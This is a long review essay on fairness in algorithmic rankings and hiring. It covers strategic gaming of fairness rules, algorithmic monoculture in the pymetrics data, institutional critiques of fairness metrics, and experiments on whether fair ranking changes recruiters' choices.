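People also respond to a ranking, and some of them will exploit a fairness rule. Suppose two providers each own two of four equally relevant listings, and a platform recommends each listing a quarter of the time. If one provider adds a copy that the platform fails to detect, each of the five listings gets a fifth of the recommendations, and that provider's share rises from 50% to 60%. Patro and colleagues also mention universities that make test scores optional to help students who can't take the test. The policy also lets students with low scores hide them. Other responses, such as learning a skill, are welcome, but a designer may struggle to reward these without rewarding the tricks.

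The fourth gap is noise in the data. Fair-ranking algorithms usually assume that the designer knows each person's relevance and group, and how much attention each position in the ranking receives. In practice, a platform may have to guess people's sex or race, and wrong guesses can harm the people a fairness rule was meant to help. Attention depends on the page layout, so a redesign can make the exposure calculations wrong. Platforms also know less about newcomers than about workers with long histories, even within one protected group, so a rule that helps the group as a whole may mainly help its established members.

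### Many employers, one ranking

An employer that deals with all four gaps still sees only its own applicants. The accountant will probably apply to several companies, and if they all use the same software, one error can count against her at all of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. It can happen without AI. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the economist Sarah Bana said that simple rules, such as requiring a college degree, can also produce similar outcomes across employers.

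*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a simple model to show that employers can lose from monoculture too. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each chooses between its own human evaluator and a vendor's algorithm, which makes fewer errors. The two human evaluators err independently, but the vendor gives both firms the same ranking, with the same errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

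In a small example calculated from one version of the model, three applicants apply and each firm cares only about getting the best one. A human evaluator ranks that person first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 42.9% |
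| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.8% | 44.0% |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with a 44.0% chance instead of the 44.2% it had before. When both use the algorithm and it puts the wrong person first, the second firm to hire must choose from the rest of the same flawed list, whereas an independent evaluator would assess the candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

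They prove that such a trap exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person ranked first on either list must still be better, on average, than the person ranked second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, which was used for the table and in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of people it puts in the wrong order. The first condition fails in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model, where sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Whether real employers face this problem therefore depends on the kind of errors in their rankings.

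The loss in the examples is also usually small. It was about 4% in one case with two firms, and in a case with three firms the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the loss can be much larger if some employees cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in this kind of model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad", provided that any two candidates are more likely to be ranked in the right order than the wrong one. On this evidence, sharing an algorithm poses little risk to employers, though it may pose more to applicants.

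### Repeated rejection in real data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. The researchers treat the rest as rejected because each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to review them all. Pymetrics kept each person's game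 results for 330 days and used them in later applications. It used 42 of its models for more than one company.

Across all positions combined, the results by race met the four-fifths rule. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, 10.6% of positions with enough data fell below four-fifths for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell below the threshold, and these received 14.7% of applications from Asian people. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. The results probably understate the problem, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

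The researchers then counted people whom the software had rejected for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. For every number of applications, the rate was significantly higher than it would have been if each decision were independent. As a rough guide, if each application had a 42% chance of rejection, independent decisions would reject about 3% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten from all ten.

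Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

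This does not prove that the shared software caused the extra rejections. Some people may suit most of these jobs less well, and good independent recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of ability. They compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. However, the experimenters had written those CVs to be equally appealing, so differences in quality could not have caused the same applicant to be rejected repeatedly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from real differences between applicants. The reuse of game results is still a good reason to think that the software contributed, because a poor result counted in a person's applications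 to other employers for almost a year.

### Does it matter who is left out?

Raghavan, who helped create the original model, has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same pool of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90, because under a shared ranking the runner-up at one firm becomes the top choice at the next. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on a single algorithm.

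Their point about totals is correct as long as the number of jobs is fixed. It applies less well to pymetrics, which used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. An applicant who scored 0.45 stayed below it however many higher-scoring people had already found work. The employers would still have filled their vacancies, so the harm lies in who goes without work, and it is worse if the same people go without repeatedly. Long unemployment can damage health and reduce a person's chances of later interviews.

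Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, because a good algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance. But gaining a qualification would not have changed a pymetrics applicant's game results, at least until she could play again. Their argument therefore depends on how a particular system works, and the critics have shown at most that some systems work badly.

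More accurate software would not necessarily help the people left out. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, found that a more accurate ranking can reduce social welfare even when there is only one firm. In their main model, the firm picks one person to interview from a ranked list and knows who already has a job. One candidate is better than the rest, who are all equally good. The best candidate is the most likely to have a job, and people with jobs are less likely to accept an offer.

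A firm that prefers unemployed candidates will look some way down a ranked list for one. If the ranking becomes more accurate, the star candidate is more likely to be near the top, so the firm doesn't look as far down. The firm always gains from the extra accuracy, but unemployed candidates get fewer interviews. If a firm prefers employed candidates, more accuracy can either raise or lower unemployed candidates' chances of an interview. Donahue and colleagues don't calculate candidates' welfare, and they note that employed people might use a competing offer to get a raise. Their main results use the Plackett-Luce model, in which the monoculture effect described by Kleinberg and Raghavan disappears, so this is a separate problem.

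### Would better models be enough?

A defender of algorithms can accept most of this and conclude that designers need better models rather than less reliance on them. Patro and colleagues partly agree. They want researchers to simulate how recruiters and applicants will respond to a fairness rule over months or years before deploying it. A platform that had simulated Ana and Ben would have alternated them from the start. To discourage copied listings, it could give more weight to features that are hard to copy, such as reviews.

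Such models need data that researchers rarely have. Patro and colleagues point out that standard data sets leave out page layouts, changes in users' behaviour and the other lists on a site. Researchers often test fair-ranking methods on records from quite different settings, such as the COMPAS reoffending scores. Selbst and colleagues warn that when designers know too little about a setting, their approximations are as likely to make things worse as better.

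Prediction also doesn't give a designer control over what other people do. Jobindex could model a client that rejects mothers of small children and rank those women higher to compensate. It could also refuse the client's instruction, which needs no model and deals with the cause. Better modelling is most useful when one organisation controls the process, can measure it and is willing to act on the results.

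No single employer is in that position with monoculture. One proposal, which Hedden and Raghavan attribute to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening so that the same people don't fail everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a more technical remedy, an "ensemble" that combines many firms' algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In theory, an ensemble can select people at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical, and competing employers would have to share their assessments of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues warn that competitors who rely on one vendor, and perhaps pool their data to train its algorithms, may end up competing less for workers.

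## The case for changing the institution that uses the ranking

Critics who want to change institutions begin with the choices that managers and politicians make before any software ranks anyone. An employer could redesign every step of its hiring and still decide alone what makes a good employee. A health system could rank its patients by real need and still have only forty places for several hundred people who qualify.

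These critics include philosophers, economists, sociologists and computer scientists, and they disagree about remedies. Most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. An institution chooses what a score predicts, and the choice serves its own goals.
2. The usual fairness measures accept that choice. They check whether people who do equally well by the institution's standard receive equal treatment.
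3. How well people do by that standard depends partly on past injustice, such as bad schools or neglected illness.
4. A ranking can therefore satisfy a fairness measure and still carry that injustice forward.

If this is right, lasting fairness requires new goals, resources or rights, and an engineer who adjusts the list can't supply them.

### Whose goals count as merit

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, set out the second premise mathematically. They point out that in most definitions of fairness, "merit" means whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity for an employer. One common definition, predictive parity, requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. Suppose every applicant is either productive or unproductive and an employer can tell which. If it hires all the productive applicants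 and nobody else, it satisfies predictive parity, even if it hires ninety men and one woman. Predictive parity can therefore be used to detect when a firm departs from its own goals through prejudice or poor prediction, but not to challenge the goals themselves.

Fairness in this sense can increase while people become less equal. Another of their examples can be simplified to four people. Two belong to an advantaged group and start with one unit of income each, and two belong to a disadvantaged group and start with nothing. One person in each group is productive, and a job adds one unit of income. The employer at first receives a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group, which then ends.

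| | Starting income | Income with subsidy | Income without subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, the firm fails predictive parity because only half of its disadvantaged recruits are productive, compared with all of its advantaged ones. Ending the subsidy restores parity but leaves one person with nothing and raises the variance of incomes from 0.19 to 0.5. The example leaves out whoever pays for the subsidy, so it doesn't establish that the subsidy is worth having.

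Kasy and Abebe also ran a simulation on the COMPAS reoffending records. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 64% of Black defendants and 60% of White defendants reoffended within two years. The estimated average time in jail was 53 days for Black defendants and 29 for White. Lowering every Black defendant's score by one point and raising every White defendant's by one made predictive parity worse (67% against 55%) but cut the gap in jail time from about 24 days to 12. They then simulated perfect prediction, which satisfies predictive parity. The racial gap was still 23 days, and jail time became much more unequal among defendants as a whole. These estimates rest on what the paper calls a strong assumption, that scores are unrelated to other influences on jail time once the recorded characteristics are taken into account.

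Some researchers propose judging an algorithm by its effect on inequality in the whole population, and asking who got to choose its goal. An auditor can partly answer the second question by inferring from an institution's decisions how much it values each person's welfare. Suppose two treatments cost the same, and a clinic treats a patient who would gain two healthy months and turns away one who would gain four. The decision makes sense only if the clinic values a month of the first patient's health at least twice as highly as a month of the second's. But the clinic may instead have misjudged who would gain more.

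The third premise is most familiar from health care. *Assessing risk, automating racism* (Benjamin, 2019) discusses the American algorithm that predicted costs and so underrated Black patients' needs. Benjamin objects to the idea that Black patients "cost less". In her view, providers spend less on Black patients because they value them less, and having the algorithm predict something better than cost would not change that attitude. She wants tools that evaluate "the production of risk by institutions" so that the public can hold institutions to account. For example, a tool might score a hospital on how often it lets patients with diabetes deteriorate, instead of scoring each patient on her chance of an emergency admission. Benjamin does not design such a tool, and its designers would have to separate the effects of a hospital's failures from those of poverty in the district it serves.

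### Formal and substantive fairness

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) distinguishes formal from substantive algorithmic fairness. The formal approach concerns whether a single decision treats similar people alike. The substantive approach also covers why people are so unequal when they reach that decision, and what happens to those who lose. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) draws a similar contrast between a fair contest at one moment and fair chances over a lifetime.

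Green starts from a mathematical result called the impossibility of fairness. Suppose 100 people from well-funded schools and 100 from poorly funded schools apply to train as accountants, and software recommends some of them.

| | Well-funded schools | Poor schools |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 45 | 24 |
| Applicants recommended | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended, and would do well | 40 | 16 |
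| Not recommended, but would do well | 5 | 8 |

A recommendation means the same thing for both groups, because in each, 80% of the recommended applicants would do well, as would 10% of the others. Computer scientists call this sufficiency. But the software fails to recommend 11% of the good applicants from well-funded schools and 33% of those from poor schools, so it violates separation, which requires equal error rates. When groups differ in how many of their members would do well, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both standards.

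Green thinks the debate over which standard to sacrifice is too narrow. Even a perfect predictor, which would satisfy both standards, would recommend 45 applicants from one group and 24 from the other. Green suggests two kinds of reform. A "relational response" reduces the difference between the groups before the decision, for instance by funding the poor schools properly. A "structural response" makes the decision matter less, for instance by opening other routes to a good living. For people at risk of kidney failure, a relational response might mean treating high blood pressure earlier in neglected districts, and a structural response might mean better dialysis for those who don't get a transplant.

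Green overstates the case by calling this an escape from the impossibility. The two standards will conflict for as long as the groups differ and predictions are imperfect, and better schools take years to change who applies. Reform can reduce the conflict and the harm it does. Green still considers formal methods appropriate where the differences between groups don't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't deepen one. People will disagree about when these conditions hold, and Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in deciding.

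### Measuring the world against an ideal

Political philosophers distinguish two ways of working out what justice requires. Ideal theorists describe a just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from actual complaints, look for their causes and ask who should put them right. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most fairness algorithms apply ideal theory on a small scale. For example, designers might assume that a just university would admit men and women at equal rates, measure how far a real university is from that, and use software to close the gap.

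Closing a gap without regard to its cause can do harm. In an earlier study, Lipton and other colleagues used real admissions data from a computer science graduate programme to test an algorithm that had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It favoured applicants who seemed likely to be women, such as those interested in human-computer interaction, a field that more women had chosen. The overall rates came out equal, but the algorithm penalised applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, including the women. This is a serious objection to algorithms that can't use gender data. It applies less to LinkedIn's Det-Greedy, which uses gender directly, though doing so can create legal problems.

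Comparisons between groups also miss wrongs done to everyone. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to all defendants regardless of their cases. No group does worse than another, but the judge wrongs every defendant. An employer who chose applicants at random would also pass most tests that compare groups.

Fazelpour and Lipton's point about responsibility is harder to apply. If unequal schooling leads to unequal hiring, we can't tell from the gap in an employer's shortlist how much of it the employer caused or ought to correct. They read the impossibility result in a similar way, as showing that an employer can't remove every disparity by itself because it controls only its own predictions. They don't offer this as an excuse, but employers could use it as one. A firm could blame the schools, and the schools could blame housing policy, while the applicant still has no job.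 Non-ideal theory needs some rule for dividing responsibility, which they leave to future work.

### "A bandage for a bandage"

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) suggests that only a whole decision-making system can be fair. Asking whether an algorithm is fair would then be a category error, which means treating something as if it had a kind of property it can't have, like asking what the number seven weighs. Selbst and colleagues had said much the same. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, adds that discrimination is often the wrong thing to look for.

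Hiring is his main example. Many employers don't know how to identify who will do a job well, and traditional interviews are not very effective. Some buy software marketed as scientific, which saves money and lets them avoid admitting that their hiring is broken. Neither buying the software nor checking and correcting it for bias improves the underlying hiring process.

This argument depends on the software being poor, and the evidence for that is only suggestive. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders audit whether its machine-learning tools predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores applicants' videos, they got much higher scores by digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to the same video. That is strong evidence against Retorio, but the lack of published evidence about other products doesn't prove that they fail. The argument is also weaker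 for a ranking based on relevant qualifications, such as an accountancy certificate.

Narayanan thinks useless hiring software would do harm even if it treated all groups alike. Applicants for jobs in shops and call centres have to play games or talk to a camera so that software can assess them, while employers rarely ask this of the psychologists and engineers who build such tools. A fairness measure applied to one tool doesn't capture this difference between jobs.

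Software that predicts well can still favor privileged applicants. Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, argues that hiring systems treat elite degrees and professional connections as competence because they are easy to measure. Xiao cites a study in which language models assigned about 72% of the roles they generated to graduates of top universities, compared with about 9% in actual data. An employer could balance its shortlist by sex and race and still favor applicants with elite degrees. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but it identifies a kind of privilege that group constraints seldom cover.

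### Should algorithms redistribute?

The critics agree that fairness measures are too narrow but disagree about what algorithms should do instead. Davis, Williams and Yang proposed "algorithmic reparation" in 2021. As Green describes it, their approach would replace fairness with reparation as the goal and give up sufficiency. In the accountancy example, software might recommend more applicants from the poor schools to make up for what those schools had failed to provide, although a recommendation would then indicate a lower chance of doing well. Green notes that American anti-discrimination law would generally bar such adjustments. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) deals with an easier case, in which the decision-maker's own objective is to reduce inequality and the algorithm has no competing goal.

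Narayanan doubts that scholars or engineers should decide how much to redistribute. In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. An investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in one of the chosen areas was less than half that of a White resident. Narayanan thinks it is up to democratic politics to decide how much of the country's racial inequality a delivery company should correct. He warns that the public will fiercely resist any fairness rule it finds unacceptable, however well philosophers defend it.

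Green also wants democratic control but gives the central role to disadvantaged communities and social movements, and expects a struggle with those who benefit from current arrangements. The two positions would conflict when most voters opposed something a disadvantaged minority needed.

Green and Narayanan both still see uses for algorithms. Green would use them to find people who need support or to clear old criminal records, but expects many other algorithms to prove unnecessary or harmful. Narayanan hopes for systems that can explain a decision and handle simple appeals.

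Anyone who wants to set algorithms aside has to say who will decide instead. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that people are biased too and harder to inspect. Narayanan cites a study in which only 10% of judges who overrode an algorithm's predictions did better than it did. Green replies that reformers needn't choose between biased software and biased people, because they can also change what the decision does to those who lose. That works well for bail, since a court can release more defendants, but less well for one vacancy with 211 applicants, because 210 of them must still be turned down.

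### What fairness measures reveal about outcomes

Narayanan writes that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The best support comes from places where people can depart from the score. When Kentucky introduced a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap, which testing the score alone could not have revealed, appeared because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities.

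When the pandemic prevented university entrance exams in 2020, British regulators used an algorithm to standardise teachers' predicted grades. *Precision justice* (Boenig-Liptsin, 2025) describes the protests that followed, where some students carried signs reading "Your algorithm doesn't know me". The algorithm had lowered 39% of students' grades, and the exam regulator's research found that poorer students were more likely to be affected. However, an official review reported that the regulators' checks had found that the gaps between disadvantaged students and others had not widened. The review attributed much of the anger to public perception. But a test for widening gaps treats the existing gaps as acceptable, and it does not address a student's complaint that her own grade is wrong.

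As a general claim, though, the premise goes too far. Where a score decides the outcome, its statistics come close to describing that outcome. Pymetrics did not recommend applicants who scored below its cut-off of 0.5, and transplant organisations must make offers in the order of the match run. A statistical comparison also exposed how the cost-based care algorithm neglected Black patients. Narayanan himself, like Fazelpour and Lipton, accepts fairness measures as diagnostics that can alert people to a problem they must then investigate.

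### Do technical fixes delay reform?

Green argues that risk scores for defendants make detention look like the proper response to risk and so hold back alternatives to jail. Many scholars make similar claims about other fields. Narayanan is sympathetic but says that the claim "is hard to test empirically". A researcher would need to know which reforms would have happened without the technical fix, and the institutions that buy fixes may have already been more or less willing to reform than others.

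There is better evidence that companies use technical fixes to deflect criticism. Fazelpour and Lipton report that pymetrics advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on a single measure. The company's own records later showed that some positions failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants. Narayanan adds that hiring vendors gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products worked. This evidence shows a motive and a means for delay, but not that employers would otherwise have rebuilt their hiring processes.

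Measuring bias has also pushed institutions to act. Amazon scrapped a CV screener after finding that it was biased against women. British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Facebook altered how it delivers advertisements, though Narayanan also cites a later outside evaluation of that change. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes. In all these cases the institution repaired or dropped an algorithm and otherwise carried on as before, so they are stronger evidence for partial repair than for deep reform.

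Green gives the example of stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Statistical analyses documented its effect on minorities and supported campaigns to change or abolish it. Those analyses measured what the police did, much as Benjamin recommends, and the police had not commissioned them to prove their own good conduct. Measurement seems more likely to help reform when outsiders control it and can publish the results, although a few cases aren't enough to establish that as a rule.

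### Can institutions be reformed?

Narayanan says that movements to reform particular institutions, such as criminal justice, seem to have a mixed record. But Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Some programmes that supported high-risk defendants also improved their well-being and reduced reoffending.

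Benjamin gives an example of rules against discrimination going unenforced. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 sought to protect Americans from discrimination when they rent or buy a home, and Facebook's own policies prohibited racial exclusion in advertising. Yet investigators found in 2017 that Facebook was approving, within minutes, housing advertisements that excluded African Americans. Structural reformers face the same problem, because new rules and rights also need someone to enforce them.

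Some of the most valuable reforms are expensive. Narayanan especially wants people to be able to get an explanation and appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over the use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud brought down the government in 2021. Even so, campaigners have found it much harder to win rights of appeal than to get statistical gaps fixed. Appeals require staff, and institutions often buy software to employ fewer people.

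These obstacles strengthen the case for partial fixes. Engineers can reorder a list within weeks, and the people on it can't wait for better schools. Green's position allows for such fixes, since Green treats large reforms as a series of small ones and judges each by whether it is desirable, would work and could win support. A fairness constraint could be one of these small reforms, provided that nobody presents it as the whole remedy.

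Some institutional changes are also modest. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by expanding access than by improving its predictions. Suppose a health system can afford either 40 places and a score that is right about who needs help in 75% of its selections, or 60 places and a cheaper score that is right in 60%. The first option reaches 30 people in need and the second reaches 36. The second option loses its advantage if the cheaper score is right half the time or less, or if the money saved on prediction pays for 10 or fewer extra places.

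## Does a fairer list of candidates lead to fairer hiring?

LinkedIn's test did not show whether its reordered search results led recruiters to hire a different mix of people. Other researchers have shown people ranked lists of candidates and recorded whom they chose.

### Choosing workers from TaskRabbit

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) recruited 1,079 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played an employer and chose workers for three jobs: helping someone move house, staffing an event and doing someone's shopping. The candidates were based on real workers from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. Participants saw each candidate's name, sex, number of completed tasks, and review and reliability scores. Every list had seven men and three women on a single page,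 and participants picked four people in order of preference.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see TaskRabbit's own ranking, a random one, or one produced by Det-Greedy, the algorithm that LinkedIn used. They chose searches in which TaskRabbit put most of the women in the bottom half. Det-Greedy moved the women to second, fourth and sixth place. The results therefore show the effect of reordering a clearly lopsided list, which is probably larger than the effect of reordering a typical one.

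The table gives women's share of participants' choices. Someone who ignored sex and picked at random would choose women 30% of the time.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Det-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
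| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

For moving work, Det-Greedy nearly tripled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four choices by only about five percentage points. Many of the women it helped would have been someone's third or fourth choice anyway. How much this matters depends on how many people the employer wants to hire or interview. A household that needs one mover will hire its first choice, so Det-Greedy's ranking could change who gets the job. A company that interviews all four choices would meet only slightly more women.

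When all four choices count, random order did almost as well as Det-Greedy, so most of that gain came from abandoning TaskRabbit's order. Det-Greedy's targets mattered more for first choices, where they added between three and six points. A random order also discards any information in the scores about who would do the job well. Sühr and colleagues could not measure that loss because no candidate in the experiment did the job.

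The researchers repeated the experiment with the sexes swapped, giving each woman's profile and place to a man, to separate the effect of sex from that of a candidate's record. In TaskRabbit's order, participants chose women first for moving work 10.3% of the time, and men with the same profiles in the same places 17.3% of the time. Under Det-Greedy, the figures were 27.7% and 25.8%. In the other two jobs, participants chose women at least as often as men with the same profiles. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers persistently prefer one sex, as in moving. Even with fair ranking, women's share of all four choices stayed lower for moving than for the other jobs, but the improvement was largest for moving, where there was most to correct.

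The effect of reordering also depended heavily on the candidates' records. In one list, several of the men had completed hundreds of tasks, while the three women had completed 7, 41 and 141. When participants chose movers from this list, Det-Greedy raised women's share of the four choices only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another list, hardly anyone had completed any tasks, and women's share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third, the women had slightly more experience than most of the men. Participants already chose them more than 40% of the time, and reordering changed little.

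This is good evidence for correcting the ranking when candidates look alike and the employer wants only one of them, but it is weaker evidence when the groups have different records. A long list of completed tasks partly reflects earlier exposure, like Ana's lead over Ben on the imaginary freelance platform, and reordering the candidates doesn't change that record.

The researchers read 100 of the longer explanations that participants gave for their choices. About one in eight said they had tried to balance the sexes, and 35% said they preferred to treat similar people alike regardless of sex. A few favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in the next. An employer with a single vacancy can't do this, so the experiment may make employers look more even-handed than they are.

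### Equal exposure, unequal shortlists

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2026), Fabris, Rus and colleagues measured both exposure and choices, so they could check whether exposure leads to selection. They recruited 142 people living in Europe through Prolific, another site for paid online tasks. Each participant drew up shortlists for ten jobs, ranging from driver to paediatric nurse. Some saw 10 candidates per job and others 20, and they had to choose either one or three. The experiment produced more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes. Most of these must be rejections, because 142 people choosing at most three candidates for each of ten jobs could make no more than 4,260 selections.

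The researchers wrote the candidates' profiles themselves and designed two equally qualified groups, one with European names and one of the same size with names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey. Half of the non-European candidates were long-term residents, whose profiles differed from the Europeans' only in the name. The others were recent migrants who had studied and worked abroad, and their profiles used less common wording, such as "line operator" where the job description said "factory operative".

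Other online workers then rated each candidate's fitness for the job from 1 to 5 without seeing names, employers or universities. The researchers used these ratings to create three rankings. The first sorted candidates by fitness. The second favoured Europeans by filling each place with the best remaining European with 80% probability, and with the best remaining non-European otherwise. The third favoured non-Europeans in the same way.

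To compare the groups' visibility, the researchers assumed that attention fades with each step down the list and calculated

exposure difference = (E − N) ÷ (E + N)

where E is the total exposure of European candidates and N that of non-European candidates. To compare outcomes, they calculated

shortlisting disparity = (P(E) − P(N)) ÷ the larger of P(E) and P(N)

where P(E) is the probability that a participant shortlists a European and P(N) the probability for a non-European. If participants shortlist 20% of Europeans and 15% of non-Europeans, the disparity is 0.25, meaning that a non-European's chance is a quarter lower. A positive number favours Europeans on both measures.

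Sorting by fitness gave the two groups almost equal exposure, but participants still favoured Europeans, with a disparity of 0.12. Europeans made up about 54% of the people shortlisted. A rule that requires equal average exposure, like the simplest one Singh and Joachims proposed, would have left this ranking unchanged.

The other two orders gave one group as much extra exposure as the other. Their effects on the shortlists looked less balanced:

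| Order | Disparity, all conditions | Disparity where position bias was strong |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring Europeans | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| By fitness | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Favouring non-Europeans | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Moving non-Europeans to the top of the list reduced the disparity to about zero but did not turn it in their favour. Fabris and colleagues consider this asymmetry important and explain it by attention discrimination, the tendency to spend less time on candidates from a group with a poor reputation. On this account, a busy reader sets a minimum standard for which candidates to consider properly. A foreign background and a low rank each make a candidate seem less promising, so a high rank only makes up for the foreign background.

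The same numbers also support a more favourable reading of fair ranking. Compared with ranking by fitness, a ranking that favoured Europeans raised the disparity by 0.10, and one that favoured non-Europeans lowered it by 0.11. Reordering had about the same effect in both directions, but participants leaned towards Europeans to begin with. The experiment is therefore evidence against using exposure as the test of fairness, but it supports changing the order as long as someone measures the shortlists and adjusts the ranking accordingly.

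Among the non-European candidates, the disadvantage also fell only on recent migrants. Across all three orders, participants shortlisted Europeans 17% of the time, long-term residents with non-European names 18% and recent migrants 12%. A foreign name alone made no visible difference. A fairness constraint that treats all non-Europeans as one group could therefore meet its target by moving up long-term residents, who weren't at a disadvantage.

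It is hard to say how much of the recent migrants' disadvantage was prejudice. Raters who couldn't see names or organisations also gave them lower scores, averaging 3.04 compared with 3.28 for long-term residents, and only the unusual wording can explain that difference. Participants who drew up shortlists also saw the foreign employers and universities. Some may have distrusted them, and others may have been unsure what they were worth. A reordering algorithm can't determine how much was prejudice, and it will repeat part of the problem if it relies on fitness scores already lowered by the wording. Fabris and colleagues suggest helping newcomers describe their experience in the terms recruiters look for.

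### What the screen and the shortlist change

Fabris and colleagues also varied how the task worked and recorded how often participants chose someone from the bottom half of the list. If the candidates were equally good and there were no position bias, participants would do this 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Choices from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Candidates similar in fitness / candidates varied | 31% / 18% |
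| Full profiles on screen / some details behind a click | 27% / 22% |
| 10 candidates / 20 candidates | 26% / 23% |
| Shortlist of three / shortlist of one | 26% / 23% |
| No mention of AI / told that AI had picked the list | 25% / 24% |

The largest difference, the drop from 31% to 18%, is the hardest to interpret because only part of it can be position bias. Every order sorted each group by fitness, so when candidates varied, the stronger ones tended to be higher up, and even a perfectly careful recruiter would have picked mostly from the top half. The clearest sign of position bias is that participants still chose from the top half about 69% of the time in jobs where all candidates were meant to be equally good.

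Participants looked further down the list when they could see each candidate's whole career without clicking. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the extra scrolling to keep people near the top. Software companies could show full profiles cheaply. A shorter list and a longer shortlist had small effects that fell just short of statistical significance on this measure, although both effects were significant for the average rank of the people chosen. Mentioning AI had no detectable effect.

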